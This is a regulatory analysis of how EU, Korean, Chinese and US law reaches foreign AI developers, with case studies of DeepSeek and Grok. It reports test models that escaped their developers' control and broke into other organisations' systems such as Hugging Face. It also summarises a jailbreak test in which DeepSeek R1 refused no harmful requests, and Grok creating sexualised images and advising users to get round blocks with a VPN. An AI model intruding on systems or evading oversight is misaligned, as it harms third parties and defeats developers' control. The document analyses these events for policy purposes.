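Suppose a Canadian company sells a new program that ranks job applicants, and a Spanish retailer buys it from a reseller in Madrid in 2028. The Canadian company is the provider, so it has most of the duties. It must check its data for bias, make human oversight possible and write technical documentation. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, declare that the program meets the requirements, add the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity), register the program in an EU database and appoint an authorised representative.

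Providers of hiring tools carry out their own conformity assessments. The Act requires an outside body to do the assessment only for some biometric systems and for products that already need one under other EU laws. The Commission may extend outside assessment to hiring tools later, but it has to consider whether there are enough qualified assessors.

The reseller in Madrid is the importer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*, it must verify before the sale that the assessment was done, that the documents, declaration and CE mark exist, and that the Canadian company has a representative. If it has sufficient reason to think the program breaks the rules, the reseller must not sell it. A distributor further down the chain must make similar but fewer checks. These are mostly checks on documents, and an importer could complete all of them without learning whether the program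 ranks women below equally qualified men.

The retailer must assign a competent person to oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the program. If the retailer suspects that the program endangers people's rights, it must stop using the program and inform the authorities. A national authority that finds a breach can order the company to correct the program, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days.

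These responsibilities can move between companies. The reseller becomes the provider if it sells the program under its own brand. A Spanish retailer also becomes the provider if it sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, because that gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the retailer with an AI developer's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

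There may also be no importer if the retailer subscribes on the Canadian company's website. The only parties in the EU may then be the retailer and the representative, and a company that ignores the Act might not appoint a representative. The authorities could still stop the retailer from using the program, but they might struggle to collect a fine in Canada. European data protection authorities have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU. Several have fined it since 2022, including the Dutch authority, which fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it.

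The Act also exempts hiring tools already on sale before December 2027 from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, though tools that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Until the rules apply, applicants have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law, although the Act already bans most tools that claim to read candidates' emotions in video interviews.

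### An open-weight model in a German medical device

If a Chinese developer posts an open-weight model on a public platform and a German company builds it into a device that helps hospitals identify urgent cases, the German company is the provider of the finished system. Once the duties for regulated products apply in August 2028, the company will have to show that the whole device meets the Act's requirements, including behaviour that comes from the Chinese model.

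The developer probably has duties too, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat offering a model for public download as placing it on the market. But the Act relaxes those duties for models under a free and open-source licence. Unless the model poses systemic risk, the developer does not have to appoint an authorised representative or give the German company documentation. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

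The German company may therefore have to find out for itself how the model fails. The Act does require suppliers to a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and access they will give. It exempts open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so the Chinese developer is supposed to sign such an agreement with the German company. But a developer whose model has a million downloads is unlikely to negotiate with everyone who builds on it, and the Act doesn't specify how this should work.

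Under the guidelines, if a developer's licence clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company counts as the provider of both the model and the product. A company that retrains a model can also become its provider, normally if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. Ordinary adaptation uses far less, so most companies that adjust an open-weight model will not take over the developer's duties.

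A person who runs the model at home for private purposes has no duties as a user under the Act. Criminals have duties under many other laws, but they are unlikely to comply with a requirement to appoint a representative. A recall, which the Act defines as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it, would not reach private copies.

If the Chinese developer ignored the Commission and had no business in the EU, the German company would face the practical pressure. It could report the developer to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. But it would be safest choosing a better-documented model, and if enough European companies did that, open-weight developers would have a commercial reason to provide the information.

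### What the Commission can remove from the market

Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the AI Office can keep a foreign model out of the EU. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that it cannot, and that its strongest power is to impose fines. But Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that fails to comply. Scannell is right in the sense that the AI Office has to act through the provider, but that should be enough when the provider has a large European business.

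The AI Office has stronger powers over a finished product. It is the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. According to the official text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, it has the powers of a national product safety authority over these systems, including the power to withdraw or recall them. The Office could therefore find it easier to remove a chatbot than the model behind it. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover, for instance if the company refuses an inspection.

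The Commission's power to demand information may prove the more useful one. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation. In June 2026, shortly before these powers took effect, Anthropic agreed to give the EU access to its Mythos model after months of requests. The Commission has since adopted rules that require it to specify the technical means and conditions of such access and how outside experts take part.

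### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The intrusions by models under test in the summer of 2026 became the first big case for these powers. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before it could enforce the rules. By early September, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide and was working with the EU's cybersecurity agency.

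OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

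As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal cases could follow in December or January and end in fines of up to 3% of turnover.

The companies' best defence is probably the Act's research exemption. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market", and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for such work before release. OpenAI's models were unreleased when they attacked Hugging Face. If the Act did not yet apply to them, OpenAI could hardly have broken it by testing them badly.

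The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The models did enter real systems, but neither company had planned a trial on anyone's real systems, so a court could decide that the failed laboratory tests do not count as real-world testing.

The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, such as these tests, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would look at each incident separately. This interpretation seems strained for a model that only a few engineers can use, but a recital gives it some support. The recital exempts a company's use of its own model if that use is purely internal, is not essential to a product for others, and does not affect people's rights. Breaking into other organisations' computers may well affect people's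 rights, so the exemption might not apply to a model that does this.

A better argument may rest on the duties that come with models already on sale. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. A company with a frontier model on the EU market must therefore have a way to manage those risks, and a badly isolated test could be evidence that it does not. Similarly, according to Stanciuc, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also not cover a test on a model already on sale. But Article 55 applies to each model with systemic risk, so the companies can reply that their duties for a released model do not extend to an unreleased one.

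Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the Commission's case-by-case approach leaves companies without legal certainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption is as broad as the companies' side would like. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

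Uuk's view fits the Act's purpose better, but the companies read several of its words more naturally, and a court could side with either. If the Commission loses the argument, a foreign developer could comply fully with the Act and still cause the same harm again. The Commission would then have to ask lawmakers for new powers while Washington is threatening tariffs over the Commission's enforcement of other digital rules.

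### Who pays for defective foreign software

The AI Act has no compensation scheme for victims, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, provides one for some of them. The revision makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

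Suppose a Dutch company imports an AI-controlled lawnmower from China, and it injures a child because the software fails to recognise the child's foot. The family could sue the manufacturer, but a Dutch judgment might be hard to enforce in China. Under the Directive they can sue the importer instead, in the Netherlands, for the full damage. The importer is liable even if it proves that it had no way to examine the software. It will have to recover the money from the manufacturer, rely on insurance, or refuse to import products from companies that cannot show how they tested them.

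If there is no importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable. If there is no representative either, the company that stores and ships the product in the EU is liable. A shop or other distributor becomes liable if it cannot name one of these parties within a month. An online marketplace can also be liable if a consumer would reasonably think the marketplace itself was supplying the product.

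This chain works well for physical products such as lawnmowers, but less well for software. An app downloaded directly from a foreign developer passes through no warehouse and may have no importer. The AI Act requires a representative in the EU only for high-risk systems and most general-purpose models, so there may be nobody there to sue over an ordinary foreign app.

The Directive also changes what victims have to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act's high-risk rules could supply many such requirements, but because those rules were postponed, victims will have fewer to cite before 2028.

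In the German hospital example, a patient injured by the device could sue the German manufacturer even if the fault lay in the Chinese model. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a model is not liable. But a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for it. A company that publishes an open-weight model to attract paying customers may be acting commercially and so could be liable too, though holding it to account would still be difficult.

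The Directive offers little to a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or a lost salary on its own. The Commission proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Companies cannot claim under the Directive, so it would not have compensated the organisations that the models entered in the summer.

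### South Korea's domestic representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of three thresholds set by government decree: total sales of at least 1 trillion won (about €600 million) in the previous year, AI service sales of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea.

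The representative deals with the science ministry on matters such as the safety measures that developers of the most powerful models must take. If the representative breaks the law while acting for the company, the law treats the breach as the company's own. This prevents a company from shifting the blame to a small local firm it hires.

The EU's requirement to appoint a representative depends much less on a company's size than Korea's does. From the end of 2027, a ten-person company in Toronto that sells a hiring tool in Spain will need a representative, but it probably wouldn't need one to sell the tool in Korea. The Korean approach spares small companies a cost that might keep them out of the market, and it still covers the services that most people use. But it fits AI risk less well, because a small developer can release a dangerous model. The EU's rule has a similar weakness only for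 open-source models, which are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The penalties differ more than the duties. A company that fails to appoint a representative in Korea faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly €18,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it collects fines under the Act. That sum is negligible for a large American company. Most will probably comply anyway, since appointing a representative costs little and an open dispute with the government could do them more harm, but a company that dislikes its safety duties has little reason to fear the law.

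### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules around the world even though no other government requires it. According to Bradford, the effect occurs only if the EU market is too large to abandon and the EU has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving their operations, and making separate versions of a product must cost more than making one that meets the strictest rules. The effect also has a legal form, in which other countries copy EU laws.

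If the effect works for AI, the Act would reduce harm well outside the EU, partly solving the problem that one country's strictness does little good alone. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe can use the results in every market, and has little reason to train a more dangerous version for Brazil. Duties that apply to the model itself should therefore spread fairly easily, unlike a chatbot's warning labels, which a company can limit to users in Europe. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2022 when the Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung also expected parts of it to spread, particularly among large American companies with high-risk systems.

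The best evidence so far comes from the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one way to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, test for severe risks and report serious incidents. They would find it awkward to run one framework for Europe and another for everywhere else.

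But this does not show that the EU caused the change. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, and 16 companies promised in Seoul to set risk limits. A law California passed in 2025 also requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework. To isolate the EU's influence, a researcher would need to find a test or safeguard that companies introduced because of the Act and then kept for customers outside the EU. The Act may have made existing promises harder to abandon, which would still be useful, but there is little public evidence of this.

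There can't yet be much evidence about high-risk systems, because the Act's duties for them have not started. The delay may weaken the Act's effect even before they start, since a company in Canada has less reason to redesign its hiring tool now if the EU might postpone the rules again.

Other governments have also copied the Act only to a limited extent. South Korea's law resembles it in imposing special duties for high-impact uses and requiring a domestic representative, but its threshold for powerful models is ten times higher and its fines are very small. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, the EU and Brazil accounted for just over half of the binding provisions on general-purpose AI. If governments were quickly adopting the Act as a legal model, more of the others should have had binding rules by the summer of 2026.

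Some companies have responded to EU rules by delaying products in Europe. Apple held back its main AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and released them there on 31 March 2025. Meta's AI assistant arrived in the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch, following a dispute over the use of Europeans' data for training. OpenAI's video generator Sora came to the EU about eleven weeks late. Most of these delays had more to do with data protection or competition law than with the AI Act, so they are evidence about the burden of EU regulation in general. The products were all eventually released in the EU, which suggests that the companies considered the market worth the effort.

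Licences for open-weight models are more direct evidence of withdrawal. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The licence for HunyuanVideo, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. These companies could divide the market by adding a paragraph to a licence, so the condition that separate versions must be expensive did not hold. Europeans could still download the same files.

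A market access rule can succeed by leading a developer to withhold a dangerous product. Europeans who cannot reach a hosted service are protected from it, but they also lose its benefits if it would have been safe. Withholding the service does not protect people in other countries, or Europeans whom someone abroad targets with the same model. The spread of EU rules would help in those cases only if developers changed the models themselves, and so far there is more evidence that they will sign a code or edit a licence.

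## Blocking a foreign chatbot: China's standing rule, DeepSeek and Grok

A government can block a foreign AI service much faster than it can write product rules or negotiate a treaty. China has had a standing rule for this since 2023. Other governments have acted case by case, most visibly against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025 and against Grok, from Elon Musk's American company xAI, in January 2026.

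### China's Interim Measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies in 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August that year and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that use a model only for research or internal work.

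Under Article 17, a provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which describes almost any popular chatbot. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains the technical requirements behind the assessment, which list 31 risks in five categories. An October 2023 draft included a rule that developers reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it was illegal or inappropriate. The risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. A foreign chatbot could therefore fail the assessment for answering questions about Tiananmen Square, even if it was very good at refusing to help with a biological weapon.

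Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the regulator notifies other authorities, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures", in the translation that PwC quotes. In practice this means blocking the service, and the threat of losing the Chinese market puts pressure on foreign providers to comply. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) points out that the Measures do not expressly forbid people or companies in China to use foreign services, and that they give regulators no power to audit a foreign provider.

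ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not officially available in mainland China, but Article 20 is only a small part of the reason. China's internet filters were blocking ChatGPT before the Measures existed. The American companies also restrict access themselves. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to majority Chinese-owned companies, even those based elsewhere. Some people in China still reach these services through resellers or virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country. Foreign companies that want to offer AI openly to the Chinese public tend to use a Chinese model. Tesla, for example, puts Grok in its American cars, but in 2025 it chose DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao for its Chinese ones.

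One advantage of China's rule over the cases that follow is that a foreign company can find out beforehand roughly what it would have to do. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the regulator has excluded a service because it is dangerous or because it is politically unwelcome.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy used data protection law. On 30 March 2023 its privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, ten days after a fault exposed some ChatGPT users' data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. A chatbot has to process what users type in order to answer them, so such an order amounts to a shutdown.

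OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day of the announcement. It restored access on 28 April, after publishing more information, giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, used the ban as a natural experiment. They tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic on the Tor network also suggested that the use of tools for getting around blocks rose significantly. The recovery suggests that many programmers quickly regained access to ChatGPT or switched to something else, though some may have gone back to working without it.

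The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante issued its order on 30 January.

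The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that DeepSeek's app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was serving Italians, whether or not it planned to. It also found that the company had a privacy policy only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and had no representative in the EU.

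The order was fast, but its effect is doubtful. It binds DeepSeek but does not require internet providers to block the website. A company that disobeys risks fines and a criminal penalty, which Italy would struggle to enforce in China. DeepSeek said it had no business in Italy, whereas OpenAI had a European business to protect in 2023. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and it later accepted the company's promise of better warnings. Those warnings would have been largely pointless if Italians had lost access to the service in January.

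### South Korea's suspension

South Korea won more cooperation from DeepSeek with a gentler approach. Its Personal Information Protection Commission persuaded the company to suspend new downloads while it fixed its privacy practices. The apps were removed from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February 2025, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. The suspension did not affect people who had already downloaded the app or who used DeepSeek on a computer. The commission could only advise them to be careful, for instance by not entering personal information, as Fortune (2025) reported.

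The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent what users typed to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, another Chinese company, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the service and had stopped sending the text on 10 April.

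The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version, though The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company accepted only some of the commission's recommendations. The commission still stopped a specific flow of data, and the Garante cannot show a comparable result. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek wanted to stay in South Korea, so the regulator had something to offer in return.

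### Berlin's notice to the app stores

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) tried to bypass DeepSeek after first asking it to act. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the company to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop transferring data to China, or make the transfers lawful. Article 46(1) of the GDPR requires safeguards when a company sends personal data to a country, such as China, whose protections the EU has not recognised as adequate. Kamp argued that the Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that German users have no effective legal remedy there.

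DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Anyone can send such a notice. The platform must review it promptly but may decide that the content is legal and leave it up. Neither company announced a removal in the months that followed.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises this approach because it makes Apple and Google judge complicated data protection disputes, and because a non-binding notice could make an app "illegal" in one EU country while it remains acceptable in another. The criticism is fair, but Kamp had few better options. A fine would have been hard to collect in China, while Apple and Google have European offices and can remove an app for a whole country. A binding order to the stores, which they could challenge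 in court, would have been better than the notice.

### Bans on government devices

Taiwan and Australia restricted only government use of DeepSeek, citing national security. Taiwan's digital ministry told government bodies on 31 January 2025 not to use it, and Australia ordered it off all government devices on 4 February. South Korean ministries and police blocked it on their own computers that month, and the Czech government banned it in public administration in July. Some American agencies and states adopted similar bans.

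These governments acted as employers and owners of computers, so they needed no power over DeepSeek and did not have to show that it had broken a law. They could also act within days. But such a ban protects only official information. A nurse in a private clinic in Sydney could still paste a patient's notes into DeepSeek, and a civil servant could use it on a personal phone.

### The Grok images

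The Grok case was about what a chatbot produced. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X, Musk's social media platform, found they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok edit it to show them undressed. Grok posted the result publicly on X.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. That is about 200,000 a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center's estimate, extrapolated from a sample, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. A regulator that took a month to act would have been too late for most of the victims in either count.

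X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. Ha noted in *Indonesia blocks Grok over non-consensual, sexualized deepfakes* that the limit did not seem to apply to the separate Grok app, where anyone could still make images. Ng and Tarigan (2026) report in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that a country blocked Grok for the first time on 10 January.

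| Country | Blocked | Legal basis | Access restored | What officials obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Ministerial Regulation 5/2020, on private online services | 1 February, after 22 days | A written commitment from X to specific measures, which the ministry would keep checking |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Probably the Communications and Multimedia Act, which requires internet providers to help prevent crimes on their networks | 23 January, after 12 days | Extra safety measures, discussed with the company on 21 January |
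| Philippines | 16 January | The president's order to keep the internet safe for Filipinos | 21 January, after 5 days | A promise to remove the image-manipulation features |

The dates and conditions come mainly from ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) and Cryptopolitan's *Grok access restored in the Philippines after developer assures changes* (2026). According to Marketing-Interactive, an Indonesian official warned that the ministry could reimpose the ban if X broke its word.

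The blocks were easy to get around. The Guardian reported within days that Grok was still answering people in Malaysia through X, which remained open. When asked about the ban, Grok's account called it "pretty lightweight" and said a VPN would get past it. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people got around the blocks. The blocks also didn't stop users in other countries from making images of Indonesian or Malaysian women.

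It is hard to say how much the three governments' blocks changed Grok. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. By then two countries had blocked Grok, but Britain had also opened an investigation and several other governments had threatened action. The Philippines blocked Grok after the announcement, so some of what it obtained may have been a change X had already made.

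The promises may not have been reliable either. Renato Paraiso, a Philippine official, said his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied. But Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot in the United States and Britain in late January still got sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they said the person pictured had not consented. Grok may have behaved differently in Manila, and X's measures applied mainly to what Grok posted publicly. Still, a regulator would want to run similar tests several times before relying on a company's assurance.

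### Britain and the EU investigate

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the law sets a high bar for a block and that the regulator was unlikely to seek one routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression.

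The Act also had a gap for images made privately with a chatbot. It covers content that users share with each other or find through a search, so Ofcom could investigate the spread of the images on X. But if a chatbot makes an image for one user without searching the web, the Act generally requires only that the provider check the user's age, and only if the image is pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok app for creating illegal images. Britain could have asked a court to block all of X over these images, but not the Grok app, where people could make the same ones in private. Indonesia had taken roughly the opposite approach, blocking Grok but not X.

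Nine months later the case was still open. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the regulator had gathered a lot of evidence and narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had also found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem the company had since fixed. Ofcom had not yet issued even provisional findings about the Grok images.

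The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the DSA. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to report to the Commission before adding a feature that could seriously change those risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission would examine whether X had met these requirements for Grok. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but it ordered none when it opened this case.

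The evidence against X looks strong. Vergnolle studied the company's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Yet the Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle argues that if the EU cannot enforce the law over child sexual abuse images, which hardly anyone disputes are illegal, it will have little chance of enforcing it over disinformation or addictive design.

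### What a company would have to change

The blocks rested on different grounds, and the ground largely determines what could end a block.

A company can fix a data protection problem by changing what data it collects, where it stores the data and what it tells users. OpenAI did this in Italy, and DeepSeek did some of it in South Korea. Kamp's objection in Berlin is harder to meet, because DeepSeek cannot change what Chinese law lets the authorities demand. Even if it stored Germans' data in Europe, it might have to hand the data over if Beijing asked.

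When a chatbot produces harmful content, the company can remove the feature or filter the output, and a regulator can test the result fairly easily by typing in the banned requests. The governments that blocked Grok could therefore set conditions and lift the block once they believed X had met them.

A company can do much less to get a ban lifted when the ban is based on national security. Taiwan and Australia were worried about who controls DeepSeek, so no privacy policy would satisfy them. These bans normally have no end date, and a government may refuse to publish its evidence. This makes national security an easy justification to abuse, although the scope for abuse is smaller when a government is only choosing software for its own staff.

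The remaining ground is model safety, the concern that the model itself can do something dangerous, such as help a user make a weapon. None of the orders against DeepSeek or Grok relied on it. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, and the University of Pennsylvania gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 harmful requests from a standard test, using techniques meant to get past its safeguards. R1 refused none of them. Cisco sells security products, so it had an interest in alarming results, but outsiders could repeat the test. The Garante did not mention any such test in its order and had no power to act on one. A chatbot that protected privacy perfectly but had no safeguards against weapons requests would have passed all the reviews that DeepSeek faced.

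Regulators used existing laws against chatbots, mostly those on privacy and online content. The EU has since gained enforcement powers over the most capable models under the AI Act. Most other governments would still have to find a breach of some other law before they could block a dangerous model.

### Downloaded weights and copies on other servers

DeepSeek had published R1's weights (its trained parameters) under a licence that lets anyone use, change and host the model, so people could still reach it if the app or website was blocked. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their cloud services in late January 2025, the same week as Italy's order, so an Italian company that lost access to DeepSeek's app could still rent the same model from an American company. Running the full R1 takes several expensive chips, but smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output run on a good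 laptop.

Whether this defeats the purpose of a block again depends on the reason for the block. The Garante was worried about personal data going to China. A copy running on a server in Frankfurt or a laptop in Milan sends nothing to DeepSeek, so using one may solve the data protection problem. The same applies to most worries about espionage, unless somebody has hidden malicious behaviour in the weights. But if the problem is that R1 will explain how to make a weapon, every copy has the same problem, and a user with a private copy can train away whatever safeguards remain.

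The images of January 2026 came from a model that xAI ran itself. The company has published the weights of some older versions of Grok, but not those of the image generator, so blocking the hosted service also blocked that tool. People who want to undress someone in a photograph can still use open-weight image models, as many "nudify" services do. Grok was unusual because it took no skill to use and published the results to a huge audience. A block can make such images harder to create and spread, even if a determined user has other options.

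A government could go further by ordering local cloud companies to stop offering a model and ordering sites such as Hugging Face to refuse downloads from its territory, though existing copies would remain.

### Blocking and censorship

When the British government threatened action over Grok, Musk wrote that it wanted "any excuse for censorship". This was a weak defence from the owner of the platform that was publishing the images. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, responds to a related suspicion, that religious conservatism lay behind the blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. It notes that all three governments cited safety, rights and accountability, and promised to restore access once X complied, a promise they kept.

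But a government that uses its blocking power well in one case can misuse it in another. Indonesia's Regulation 5/2020 gives the ministry broad authority over platforms that carry "prohibited content" or do not co-operate with the state, according to Antara, Indonesia's national news agency. Prohibited content includes anything that disturbs public order, which could cover a news report about a protest. In July 2022 the ministry used the regulation to block PayPal, the games shop Steam and Yahoo because they had not registered with the government, though nobody had accused them of harming anyone. In the Philippines, the Supreme Court in 2014 struck down part of a cybercrime law that had let the justice department block material without a judge's approval, so it is unclear whether officials there can legally order a quick block on their own authority.

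Defenders of blocking reply that nothing else works in time. Indonesia acted within about two weeks of the first reports, while Britain and the EU had reached no decision by late autumn. That difference matters a great deal when 200,000 images of victims are appearing each day. xAI answered Fortune (2026)'s request for comment on the bans with "Legacy Media Lies", so it seems unlikely that the company would have responded to a polite request.

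The reply is right about speed, but a block is not the only fast remedy. X could have switched off the image feature in an hour, so regulators needed a quick way to make it do so. An urgent order to disable that one feature, backed by a heavy daily fine, would have left the rest of Grok available to people who used it for homework or translation. The EU can already do a version of this through its interim measures. But such an order works only against a company with money or staff within regulators' reach, which X has in Europe and DeepSeek does not. If a company ignores orders, a block may be the only remedy left.

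Much of the danger of censorship depends on who decides to block a service and how long the block lasts. The Garante is independent of the government, published its reasons and told DeepSeek that it could appeal to a court within 60 days, the period allowed for a company abroad. In Indonesia, a minister decided to block Grok under a regulation that a ministry had written. A law could let officials block a service at once, require them to publish their evidence, and end the block after 30 days unless a judge renewed it. None of the three Grok blocks lasted longer than 22 days, so this limit would not have shortened any of them.

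## American bans on foreign software and controls on chips

The United States can refuse foreign technology because of who controls its maker, even if nobody has shown that the product does harm. The Commerce Department has used this power to keep Chinese and Russian software out of new cars, and officials have considered using it against Chinese AI models. The department also controls exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train such models.

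The power over imports dates from May 2019, when President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to information and communications technology. His order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. According to *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Secretary of Commerce may prohibit a transaction if the technology comes from a person or company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct. The transaction must also pose an undue risk of sabotage, a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety. The Secretary can also ban a whole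 class of transactions.

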